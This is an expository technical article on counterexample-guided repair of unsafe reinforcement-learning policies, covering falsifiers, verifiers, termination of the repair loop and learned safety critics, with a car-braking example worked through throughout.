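# Counterexample-guided repair of unsafe reinforcement-learning policies with a safety critic, and its effect on return

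## What is an unsafe policy, and what does removing a counterexample mean?

Counterexample-guided repair is a method for fixing a reinforcement-learning policy that works well in most situations but fails dangerously in a few. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps each situation to an action. Researchers search for counterexamples, which are starting situations from which the policy fails, and change the policy until the search finds no more. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, proposed guiding these changes with a safety critic, a learned model that predicts whether the policy will fail from a given start. The open questions are whether repair can make a policy safe from every start and how much it reduces performance.

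### States, actions and return

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment step by step. At each step, the policy maps the environment's current state to an action, and the environment moves to a new state and issues a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. One run from an initial state to the end is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

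The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most methods multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching the reward sooner. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximize the average return over the initial states.

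This procedure does not treat safety separately from reward. A designer can attach a negative reward to a crash, but good episodes can outweigh it. Work on repair therefore defines safety separately, by fixing a set $C$ of safe states and calling a trajectory safe if it never leaves $C$. A satisfaction function $c(s)$ is at least 0 exactly when the state $s$ is in $C$. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) used such functions to judge the outputs of ordinary networks, where a single input gives a single output. For a policy, the function has to stay non-negative along a whole trajectory.

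### A car and a wall

A car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s. Its starting gap to the wall, $p_0$, is drawn uniformly from 30 to 40 m. Every second, the gap shrinks by the current speed. If the gap was at most $\theta$ metres at the start of that second, the speed then drops by 5 m/s, unless the car has already stopped. The state consists of the gap and the speed, the action is to brake or roll on, and the policy's only parameter is the braking threshold $\theta$. The safe set contains every state with a gap of at least zero, so the gap can serve as the satisfaction function.

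The car needs 15 m to stop, covering 10 m in the second when the policy triggers the brakes and 5 m in the next. A braking threshold of 20 m can still be too short, because the policy reads the gap only once a second and the car moves 10 m between readings.

| Start | Gap at each second, with $\theta = 20$ (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 30, 20, 10, 5 | stops 5 m short |
| 31 m | 31, 21, 11, 1, −4 | crash |
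| 34 m | 34, 24, 14, 4, −1 | crash |
| 35 m | 35, 25, 15, 5, 0 | stops exactly at the wall |
| 40 m | 40, 30, 20, 10, 5 | stops 5 m short |

The car crashes from every start strictly between 30 and 35 m. After one second its gap is between 20 and 25 m, just above the threshold, so it keeps going, and a second later less than 15 m remains. These counterexamples make up half of the range. The car does not crash from either end of the range, so testing only the nearest and farthest starts would reveal no problem.

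A counterexample is an initial state, but the mistake may come later. When the car starts at 34 m, the fatal decision is to roll on at 24 m. One second later, at 14 m and still at 10 m/s, the car is inside the safe set, but no action can prevent a violation. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car already going too fast to brake in time to explain why blocking the last action before a violation is not enough. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues) calls the fatal decision a fault, and notes that most decisions on an unsafe run may be good.

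Emergency braking is a standard example in this field. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tutorial, uses it with the same two state variables and the same requirement that the distance stay above zero at all times. Trained policies can fail at braking, as hand-written thresholds can. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) compares five training methods on a braking task, running each policy from the same 15 initial states. All five methods were designed to respect safety constraints, but three produced policies that violated the physical stopping condition from at least one of those states.

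### An average in the objective, every start in the constraint

Boetius and Leue state their problem for a deterministic constrained Markov decision process. Its ingredients are the ones above: states, actions, a transition function that gives the next state, a reward function $r$, a safe set and a set $S_0$ of initial states. "Deterministic" means that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Once the policy is fixed, the initial state then settles the entire trajectory, and so it makes sense to call the initial state itself a counterexample. The problem is

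$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s_t) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ and all } s_0 \in S_0.$$

The objective averages over initial states, while the constraint applies to each one separately. If cars started between 30 and 35 m only once in a million trips, the crashes would have almost no effect on the expected return, but the policy with $\theta = 20$ would violate the constraint just as badly.

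This gap between the average and the worst case appears even in CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The reward there already covers safety completely, since every step earns a point until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) took six decision-tree policies with near-maximal average return and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps, but all six proofs failed. A failed proof can be a false alarm, but *VESPA* also found actual episodes in which two of the six policies failed. For one of those two, only 12 of 100 million sampled starts led to failure, so a test of 1,000 random episodes has about one chance in 8,000 of including a bad start. The length of the check also matters, because all six policies were provably safe for the first 10 steps, which is as far as earlier work on this task had looked.

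The term "constrained Markov decision process" usually implies a weaker constraint than the one used here. In the standard version, each step has a cost, and the *expected* total cost must not exceed a limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts that version and states that it gives no guarantee for individual trajectories. For example, if each crash of the car has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, a threshold of 24 m satisfies the constraint even though the car still crashes from every start strictly between 34 and 35 m, a tenth of the range.

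Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) compare the two kinds of constraint in *Safe Score Matching* and choose the hard one, but allow it to fail on a set of initial states that has probability zero. A cost limit of exactly zero would be nearly equivalent, since costs that are never negative can average to zero only if almost every initial state has zero cost. Boetius and Leue require safety from every initial state, so their problem has no solution if even one initial state is unsafe under every policy.

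*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating safety as one concept. The meanings it lists include keeping expected cost within a budget, never leaving a safe set, avoiding accidents while learning, and being safe once deployed. Repair aims for a finished policy that never leaves the safe set. It does not try to limit simulated crashes during training.

### Finding counterexamples

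Boetius and colleagues distinguish two kinds of search tool, falsifiers and verifiers. Both report only real counterexamples. A falsifier may miss some, but a verifier is guaranteed to find one if any exist, so if it finds none, the policy is proven safe. Running the car from 30, 35 and 40 m is a very poor falsifier. It finds no counterexamples, but this doesn't prove the policy safe. Random sampling does much better on the car, where half of all starts fail, but would be close to useless on the CartPole policy with 12 failures in 100 million.

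Few tools for policies meet the strict definition of a verifier. Computing exactly which states a system can reach is often intractable and, as Kresse and colleagues point out, undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour. Practical verifiers instead compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state but may also contain unreachable ones. If this set stays inside $C$, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the policy may be unsafe, or the tool may have raised a false alarm.

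The car example shows how false alarms arise. A threshold of 25 m is safe from every starting state. After two seconds, the cars that have begun to brake are 10 to 15 m from the wall at 5 m/s, and the others are 15 to 20 m away at 10 m/s. To save memory, a verifier might merge the two groups into one box, with gaps from 10 to 20 m and speeds from 5 to 10 m/s. That box includes a car 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, which would crash, although no real trajectory reaches that state.

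How often this happens depends on the tool and the task. In MountainCarContinuous, a task with two state variables, a car must swing its way out of a valley and fails if it doesn't reach the goal in time. König and colleagues found that 98.6% of the start regions their verifier could not prove safe on this task contained a concrete failing episode. Their verifier did worse on CartPole, where small errors accumulate over many steps and the computation often ran out of memory.

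### Why repair a policy at all?

Repairing a policy means changing a trained policy so that it becomes safe and still does its job. Boetius and colleagues make safety the primary goal and performance the secondary one, and they allow different measures of performance, such as the original training loss or the distance between the old and new parameters. Kresse and colleagues seek a controller that is certified safe and keeps as much of the original behaviour as possible. Neither performance in this broad sense nor preserved behaviour is quite the same as high return. A policy that stays close to the original can still lose a lot of reward through one badly placed change, and a policy that changes a great deal can earn more.

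The obvious alternative to repairing an unsafe policy is to discard it and train another. One argument against this, made by König and colleagues, is that finding a policy unsafe doesn't show how to produce a safe one, so a developer who starts afresh each time has to train and verify candidates until one happens to pass. This argument is plausible, given how rare some failures are, but their experiments don't measure how much training and verification this would take. The baseline in their adaptation experiments continues training the same policy from its ordinary starting states instead of training a new one.

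Another risk of retraining, according to Kresse and colleagues, is that it alters the policy everywhere and can introduce new failures. Cascioli and colleagues argue that retraining with a penalty on the faulty decisions neither guarantees that the faults disappear nor keeps the changes small. Both objections also apply to many repair methods, since a common way to repair a neural network is to train it further. Starting from the old parameters makes good behaviour more likely to survive but does not guarantee it.

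### Two readings of "removing"

In papers on repair, removing a counterexample means changing the policy so that this initial state no longer leads to an unsafe state. For example, with the threshold at 24 m instead of 20 m, a car that starts at 34 m has gaps of 34, 24, 14 and 9 m and stops. The start at 34 m is still in $S_0$, but it is no longer a counterexample.

The other reading of "removing a counterexample", deleting the state from the training data, hides the failure without fixing it. If every start between 30 and 35 m is deleted from the training episodes of the policy with $\theta = 20$, the policy no longer crashes in training. No crash is then left to push the threshold up, so real cars that start at 34 m still hit the wall.

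Rare starts have little influence on training even when they are kept, and deleting them reduces that influence to zero. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, note that ordinary training can give too little weight to unlikely but important states because it seldom visits them, and that doing well from the training starts does not imply doing well from others.

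Actual removal methods instead give counterexamples more weight. Boetius and colleagues list adding counterexamples to the training set as one established technique. In the formal version of their algorithm, every counterexample found so far becomes a constraint that the next set of parameters must satisfy. König and colleagues trace each failure back to an earlier region of states from which the policy went wrong, and start half of all further training episodes in such regions.

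Shrinking $S_0$ itself is legitimate, although it looks like deleting a counterexample. If a barrier guaranteed that no car ever started closer than 35 m, the policy with $\theta = 20$ would be safe from every remaining start. But the barrier would make the car safe without changing the policy, so the guarantee would last only as long as the barrier did.

Removing one counterexample also doesn't guarantee that nearby states are safe. The 24 m threshold prevents a crash for the car at 34 m, but a car at 34.5 m passes 24.5 m without braking and ends up half a metre inside the wall.

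## How does the repair loop work, and does it always end?

One repair can leave nearby starting states unsafe, so repair methods search again after every change and stop when a search finds no counterexamples. It is not obvious that this loop always ends.

### The loop, step by step

The loop in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* maintains a set $S^c$ of every counterexample found so far.

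1. Search for initial states from which the current policy fails, and put them in $S^c$.
2. Change $\theta$ until the policy is safe from every state in $S^c$, while keeping the return as high as possible.
3. Search again with the new policy, and add any new counterexamples to $S^c$.
4. If any state in $S^c$ is still a counterexample, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Step 2 takes a lot of computation for a policy, because testing a single initial state requires simulating a whole episode. The safety critic is meant to reduce that computation. But the loop can run forever even if step 2 always succeeds.

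In the car example, suppose the first search returns the start at 34 m and step 2 always makes the smallest change that works. The threshold rises to 24 m. The next search might return 34.5 m, which raises the threshold to 24.5 m, and the one after that 34.75 m, which raises it to 24.75 m. Every threshold below 25 m leaves some starts unsafe. If each search returns the midpoint of the remaining unsafe starts, the threshold approaches 25 m but never reaches it.

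The loop keeps old counterexamples because a new repair can undo an earlier one. This doesn't happen with the car, where a higher threshold never undoes an earlier repair, but it can happen with other policies. Suppose a policy has one steering parameter $\theta$, start A is safe only if $\theta$ is at least 1, and start B is safe only if $\theta$ is at most 3. Suppose also that the return is highest at $\theta = 0$ and second highest at $\theta = 4$. With only A in the set, step 2 picks 4, and B fails. With only B in the set, step 2 goes back to 0, and A fails again. A loop that discarded old counterexamples would switch between 0 and 4 forever, whereas with both starts in the set it has to pick a value between 1 and 3.

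If the loop ends, the policy is proven safe only when a verifier did the last search, since a falsifier may have missed a counterexample. For instance, with the car's threshold at 24 m, 20 random test drives have a 12% chance of missing every remaining counterexample.

Falsifiers are usually faster than verifiers, so it makes sense to use a falsifier for most of the loop and a verifier at the end. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that does this for ordinary neural networks. A general-purpose optimiser searches for the input with the lowest value of the satisfaction function. The tool then resumes training with a penalty for each counterexample, and doubles the penalty weight of any counterexample that still violates the specification. Once the fast search finds nothing, a verifier checks the network, and if it finds a counterexample, repair resumes.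 The tool also stops after a fixed number of repair steps, so the loop always ends, but the network may still be unsafe.

### A growing list in place of infinitely many constraints

A policy has finitely many parameters but has to be safe from infinitely many initial states. Problems of this shape, with a separate constraint for every point of an infinite set, belong to robust optimisation. Boetius and colleagues put the repair of ordinary networks in this form:

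$$\min_{\theta}\ J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } x \in X.$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $f$ is the satisfaction function, and $J$ is the quantity to minimize, such as the training loss. For a policy, $X$ would be $S_0$, $J$ would be the negative of the expected return, and the safety value would replace $f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x))$.

Step 2 solves the same problem with a finite list of inputs in place of the infinite set $X$. Step 3 holds $\theta$ fixed and looks for an input at which $f$ is negative. Each pass through the loop therefore adds at least one constraint to the finite problem.

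The scheme is older than neural-network repair. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, describes a version that Mutapcic and Boyd published in 2009, based on a method from 1960. Their loop stops when no constraint is violated by more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, and in practice it often gets close to the best solution in very few rounds.

Boetius and colleagues also prove that whenever the loop ends, its output solves the full problem. A finite list of constraints is less restrictive than the full set, so the lowest cost under the list can't be higher than the lowest cost under the full set. If the best solution for the list satisfies every constraint, no other solution that does so can have a lower cost.

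For a policy, this would mean that repair gives up no more return than safety requires. But the result assumes that step 2 finds a global optimum. Gradient-based training finds a local optimum at best, so the repaired policy is at best optimal among policies with similar parameters. Some of the return lost in a real repair may therefore be due to imperfect training.

### Cases in which the loop must end

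Boetius and colleagues' termination proofs assume an optimal verifier, which always returns the input with the worst violation. Most available verifiers are early-exit verifiers, which stop at the first counterexample they find.

In the simplest case, the constraint is linear in the input and the input set is a closed polytope, such as a box. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, so the worst counterexample is always a corner. Once a corner is on the list, step 2 keeps it safe, and it can't come up again. The loop therefore ends after at most one repair per corner, whatever the cost $J$. This case covers linear regression models, linear support vector machines and deep networks without non-linear activations. The number of corners can be large, though, since a box in 20 dimensions has about a million.

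The same theorem covers a linear policy, $a_t = K s_t$, in a linear environment, $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t$, if the satisfaction function is also linear. The state after $t$ steps is $(A + BK)^t s_0$, which is linear in the initial state however complicated its dependence on $K$. An episode of fixed length therefore produces one linear constraint per time step, and the argument about corners applies to each. The argument no longer applies if the policy is a neural network with non-linear activations, or if the brakes have a maximum force.

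A second theorem covers single neurons with ReLU or sigmoid activation. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. Its output isn't linear, but as one input increases and the others stay fixed, the output either never falls or never rises. Any worst counterexample in a box can therefore be moved to a corner, one axis at a time, without making the violation smaller. Again there are only finitely many corners, so the loop ends if the search chooses corners over equally bad points.

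Neither argument extends to a whole network, because the worst input can lie anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the parameters change. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the repair loop always terminates for neural networks with bounded inputs, the case that matters most in practice.

### Cases in which the loop can run for ever

With unbounded inputs, even an optimal verifier can't guarantee an end. Boetius and colleagues show this with a small model that has one parameter. Write $[z]^+$ for $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The cost is $[-\theta]^+$, and the constraint is

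$$[\theta - x]^+ + [-\theta]^+ - 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for every real number } x.$$

If the loop starts at $\theta = 1$, the cost is zero. Every $x$ of at least 1 violates the constraint equally badly, so the search may return $x = 1$. The repairs with the lowest cost are positive values of $\theta$ that exceed $x$ by at least 1, so $\theta$ becomes 2. The next search may return $x = 2$, and $\theta$ becomes 3. The loop continues this way forever, although $\theta = -1$ satisfies the constraint for every $x$. It never chooses $-1$, which has a cost of 1, because some larger positive value always has zero cost and satisfies the constraint for every counterexample found so far. If no input could exceed 100, the loop would end at $\theta = 101$.

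An early-exit verifier can keep the loop from ending even when the inputs are bounded and the model is linear. In the example from Boetius and colleagues, the model outputs $\theta - x$ for inputs from 0 to 1, the output must be at least 0, and the objective is to minimize $|\theta|$. The optimal safe value is $\theta = 1$. Training without constraints gives $\theta = 0$, so every positive input is a counterexample. Suppose the $N$-th search returns $x = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{N+2}$. The repair that minimizes $|\theta|$ sets $\theta$ equal to that $x$.

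| Repair | Counterexample $x$ | New $\theta$ | Inputs still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 0.167 | above 0.167 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | above 0.25 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 0.30 | above 0.30 |
| 8 | 2/5 | 0.40 | above 0.40 |
| 98 | 49/100 | 0.49 | above 0.49 |

Every counterexample in the table is real, and every repair is the best possible for the list so far. Yet $\theta$ stays below ½ forever, so more than half of the inputs remain unsafe. An optimal verifier would return $x = 1$, where $\theta - x$ is lowest. The first repair would then set $\theta = 1$, and the loop would end.

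The sequence in the table is contrived. If each search instead picked at random among the unsafe inputs, the distance from $\theta$ to 1 would halve on average with every repair, and after 20 repairs it would average about a millionth. The loop would still not end in exact arithmetic, but the remaining violation would soon be negligible.

The worst counterexample is not always the best one to remove, as the car example shows. With a threshold of 20 m, the start at 31 m leads to a worse crash than the start at 34 m, with the car ending up 4 m inside the wall instead of 1 m. But repairing the start at 31 m raises the threshold only to 21 m, while repairing the one at 34 m raises it to 24 m. The car also has no worst counterexample, because crashes get worse as the start approaches 30 m from above, but the start at exactly 30 m is safe. A search that always returned a start 10 cm above this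 edge would need about 50 repairs to raise the threshold to 25 m.

Turan, Jäschke and Kannan (2023), in *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs*, report a similar effect in general optimisation. They study the classical Blankenship–Falk algorithm, which is the same loop with worst counterexamples. In one small problem, it needs 27 counterexamples to reach the optimal objective value, although a single well-chosen point would be enough. They also point out that, for continuous functions on bounded sets, the algorithm's objective value converges to the optimum, but the algorithm may never reach a point that satisfies every constraint. Neural networks may be better behaved than continuous functions in general, but these results don't imply it.

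### What happened in experiments

Boetius and colleagues also ran the loop on four kinds of network, two of which matter most here. The first is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network turns five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft into scores for five pieces of steering advice. The experiments covered the 34 networks that violated one safety property, which forbids ranking "clear of conflict" last when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The second is an image classifier for the MNIST handwritten digits, which had to give the same answer after small changes to the image. The researchers repaired it 50 times, each time for a different group of 25 images.

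The early-exit verifier did better than the theory suggests. In their conference talk, Boetius and colleagues reported that it led to faster repair in 97% of ACAS Xu cases and 86% of MNIST cases. The optimal verifier needed fewer repairs in 79% of ACAS Xu cases and 56% of MNIST cases, but each of its searches took so long that it was usually slower overall. Within a three-hour limit, the loop repaired every case in both benchmarks with the early-exit verifier, but only 82.5% of ACAS Xu cases and 96% of MNIST cases with the optimal one.

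Falsifiers gave mixed results. The falsifier BIM starts from random inputs and follows the gradient towards lower values of the satisfaction function. Using BIM first and the early-exit verifier afterwards was the fastest method in 70% of the MNIST cases. On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples, although every network had some, so a repair loop that used only BIM would have accepted faulty networks.

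Some repairs failed, either because time ran out or because step 2 couldn't remove the counterexamples it had. Boetius and colleagues found no run with an exceptionally high number of repairs, which would be the sign of an endless loop. This is decent evidence that endless loops are rare on small networks with bounded inputs, but it doesn't settle the open case, because a time limit of a few hours would also stop a slow loop early.

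The kind of search had almost no effect on typical performance. Median accuracy on MNIST was 97.4% or 97.5% with every method. But it had a large effect on at least one ACAS Xu network. On ACAS Xu, accuracy is the share of inputs for which the repaired network gives the same advice as the original. Repair with *SpecRepair*'s own falsifier reduced this network's accuracy to 14.5%, whereas repair with the early-exit verifier alone kept it at 99.5%. Both repaired versions passed verification, and their scores differed from the original's by similar amounts on average. Many scores were probably nearly tied, so small changes altered the ranking.

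Bauer-Marquart and colleagues had seen the same 14.5% in their earlier experiments. *SpecRepair* repaired 28 of 36 ACAS Xu tasks in those experiments, timed out on six, and verification was inconclusive on the other two. A competing tool, nRepair, repaired 29, but its median agreement with the original networks was 87.6%, compared with 99.5% for *SpecRepair*.

All these experiments tested single outputs. An ACAS Xu network controls an aircraft, but the safety property concerns one piece of advice at a time, and nobody simulated the flight that follows. The results therefore don't show how often the loop ends for a policy whose mistakes build up over an episode.

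### Margins and later results

A safety margin can prevent endless repair sequences. Suppose step 2 must raise the satisfaction function to at least $\mu > 0$, instead of just to zero, at every listed counterexample, and that the function's value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, whatever the parameters. The value at a new counterexample is negative, so that counterexample must lie more than $\mu/L$ away from every old one. A bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop ends, even with an early-exit verifier. In the example with output $\theta - x$, a margin of 0.0001 limits the loop to 10,000 repairs. Boetius and colleagues used a margin of this size in their experiments, though not in their theorems, and this may help explain why they saw no endless runs.

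The conditions are demanding because step 2 has to succeed every time and $L$ has to stay bounded while training changes the weights. For a policy, $L$ must also cover the whole trajectory, where a small difference between two starts can grow at every step. In the car example, no finite $L$ exists. With a threshold of 24 m, the car stops 9 m short of the wall when it starts at 34 m, but crashes when it starts one centimetre farther away. A margin on the final gap would therefore change nothing. It would help to add a margin to the parameter instead. If every repair raised the threshold 1 m more than necessary, the repair for the 34 m start would set it directly to 25 m, which is safe.

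Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, proves a closely related result for a different task, finding a contraction metric, which certifies that a system's trajectories converge towards one another. His verifier checks a finite grid of points and requires a margin large enough to cover the gaps between them. If the learner can always satisfy the margin at every point found so far, the loop ends within as many rounds as there are grid points. Preciado warns that this number can be enormous and that real training doesn't guarantee the learner will always satisfy the margin.

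He also describes how such a loop can stall. If training requires a smaller margin than the verifier does, a candidate can satisfy the training objective and still fail verification. The training loss is then zero everywhere, so the parameters stop changing. Policy repair can stall similarly when a verifier raises false alarms. For example, if it rejects the car's safe threshold of 25 m, step 2 has no crash to remove. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls it a challenge to train an easily verifiable model from counterexamples alone, and recommends including the verifier's bounds in the training objective.

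Stronger guarantees exist for simpler families of candidates. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, compare eight approaches to finding Lyapunov functions, energy-like functions that prove a system stable. Five of the eight, including their own, are proven to terminate. These five use candidates whose valid parameters form a convex set, such as weighted sums of fixed terms. Each counterexample then rules out everything on one side of a plane in parameter space, and the search ends when it finds a solution or when the remaining space is too small to contain one. *Counter-example guided inductive synthesis of control Lyapunov functions for uncertain systems* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for linear systems with uncertain coefficients. After finitely many rounds, its method returns a controller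 with its certificate or reports that none of the required form exists.

The choice of the next candidate also affects whether the loop ends. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018) obtains a finite bound on the number of iterations by choosing a point near the middle of the remaining parameter space, so that every counterexample removes a sizeable part of it. The smallest possible repair instead stays at the edge of that space. If the car's threshold may be anything up to 40 m, the counterexample starting at 34 m leaves the range from 24 to 40 m, and the midpoint, 32 m, is safe at once. However, this threshold is too cautious, since a car that starts at 32 m would stop 17 m from the wall instead of 7 m.

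Whether the repair loop always ends is still an open question for neural networks, whose valid parameters don't generally form a convex set. In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues still cited Boetius and colleagues for the point that repair by further training isn't guaranteed to terminate. Kresse and colleagues' own method is guaranteed to terminate, but it works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose from a finite list of actions in each.

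## How does a learned safety critic guide the repair?

Whether the loop ends matters only if step 2 can change the policy until every known counterexample is safe. For an ordinary network such as an image classifier, gradient training can often do this directly. A policy is harder to repair, and *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* proposes using a safety critic to make it easier.

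### Why not optimise the constraint directly?

Checking the constraint in simulation can take many simulator steps. For example, with 100 known counterexamples, 200-step episodes and 1,000 gradient steps of training, checking every counterexample after every gradient step would take 20 million.

The gradient is a second obstacle. Each state depends on the policy's parameters $\theta$ through the latest action and also through the previous state, which earlier actions produced. With $P$ for the transition function and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, the chain rule gives

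$$\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial \theta} = \left(\frac{\partial P}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta}{\partial s}\right)\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta}{\partial \theta}.$$

The term in brackets multiplies the gradient at every step, so its effect compounds. Over 200 steps, a factor of 1.1 would make the gradient grow about 190-million-fold, while a factor of 0.9 would leave less than a billionth of it. Boetius and Leue give two reasons for not optimising the constraint directly: exploding gradients and the computation needed for simulation. The formula also requires derivatives of the simulator, which many simulators don't provide.

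In the car example, the gradient is exactly zero. A car that starts at 34 m measures its gap at 34, 24 and 14 m, so every threshold from 14 m to just under 24 m produces the same crash. Raising the threshold slightly from 20 m changes nothing, so the gradient gives no indication that 24 m would work.

### The safety value

The safety value of a state is the lowest value of the satisfaction function along the trajectory that the policy produces from there:

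$$V(s_0) = \min\{c(s_0),\, c(s_1),\, c(s_2),\, \dots\}.$$

The safety value is negative exactly when the trajectory leaves the safe set. With a threshold of 20 m, it is 5 for the start at 30 m and −1 for the start at 34 m.

Separating the first term from the rest gives

$$V(s_0) = \min\big\{c(s_0),\ \min\{c(s_1),\, c(s_2),\, \dots\}\big\} = \min\{c(s_0),\, V(s_1)\}.$$

For any state $s$ and the state $s'$ that follows it under the policy, $V(s) = \min(c(s), V(s'))$. In an episode of fixed length, the last state $s$ has value $c(s)$, and the values of earlier states depend on how many steps remain.

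A safety critic is a network $\tilde V$ that approximates $V$. One way to train it is to use the lowest $c$ in the rest of each recorded episode as the target. Another is to take single transitions from $s$ to $s'$ and reduce the squared difference between $\tilde V(s)$ and the target $\min(c(s), \tilde V(s'))$, which uses the critic's current estimate at $s'$. Repeating this update spreads the low value of a failure backwards along the trajectory, until the harmless-looking state 34 m from the wall also has a value near −1.

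Training the critic requires both safe and unsafe trajectories, because without failures it has no negative values to learn. Boetius and Leue point out that unsafe trajectories are available in repair, as someone has already seen the policy fail.

### Wrong solutions and discounting

A critic can satisfy the recursion and still be wrong. If a car has stopped safely 5 m from the wall, its next state is the same state, so the recursion reads $V = \min(5, V)$. The correct value, $V = 5$, satisfies this equation, but so does $V = -100$, and that error would spread to every starting state from which a car reaches that spot. Setting the value at the end of each episode rules this out, but tasks without a natural end need another remedy.

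Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed the ambiguity with a discount factor. Their work comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can stay safe. According to a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, the classical computation on a grid of states is practical only up to about six dimensions. Fisac and colleagues learned the values instead, for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions. In the notation used here, their equation is

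$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,c(s) + \gamma \min\big\{c(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

Each update now multiplies the difference between any two candidate solutions by at most $\gamma$, so there is only one solution, which is 5 for the stopped car.

With a maximum over actions, the value describes the safest possible behaviour, but repair depends on what the current policy will do. From 34 m, a car that brakes immediately stops 19 m from the wall, so the best achievable value is 19, although the policy with $\theta = 20$ crashes. Repair therefore has to use the policy's own action in place of the maximum.

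Discounting also distorts the values, even with that replacement. The table applies the discounted equation to the crash from 34 m, assuming that the crashed car stays where it is.

| Gap (m) | True safety value | With $\gamma = 0.9$ | With $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | −1 | 6.33 | −0.21 |
| 24 | −1 | 3.26 | −0.55 |
| 14 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.80 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.95 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

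With $\gamma = 0.9$, a perfectly trained critic would classify this counterexample as safe by a wide margin, because the large gaps early in the episode outweigh the crash. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) follow Fisac and colleagues in raising $\gamma$ from 0.85 to 1 during training, which removes the distortion by the end. Another option is to replace every positive value of $c$ with zero, which gives the start at 34 m a discounted value of −0.66, the correct sign, even with $\gamma = 0.9$. But every safe start then has a value of exactly zero, so a small error in the critic can make it look unsafe.

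Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, avoid discounting, which they argue makes critics less accurate and forces users to add cautious thresholds. Their critic labels each state-action pair as safe or unsafe. They prove that every solution of their undiscounted recursion, except a useless one that labels everything unsafe, marks out a region in which some policy can stay safe forever. They include states already known to be safe to steer training away from the useless solution. They also train until the critic gets every label in the data right, recompute the labels with the updated critic, and repeat until nothing changes. In preliminary tests on a pendulum, their critic did better than the one from Fisac and colleagues.

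In *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) replace the minimum over time with a cost that accumulates along the trajectory, as rewards do in ordinary reinforcement learning. They prove that the resulting equation has a unique bounded solution whose sign shows which states can reach a given target set. For a discounted version, they also prove that value iteration, a standard learning procedure, converges to the right solution as the time step shrinks. These results are for exact value functions, and a neural critic adds approximation errors.

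### Critics that predict the probability of failure

Many safety critics predict how likely a failure is, without measuring how bad it would be. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) introduced one called SQRL. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, it satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Training needs only a signal that a failure has occurred, not a distance to the wall. It also works in random environments, where the minimum-based recursion is much less useful. As Ganai and colleagues explain, that recursion would give an average of worst violations, and a random policy has some chance of a violation from most states.

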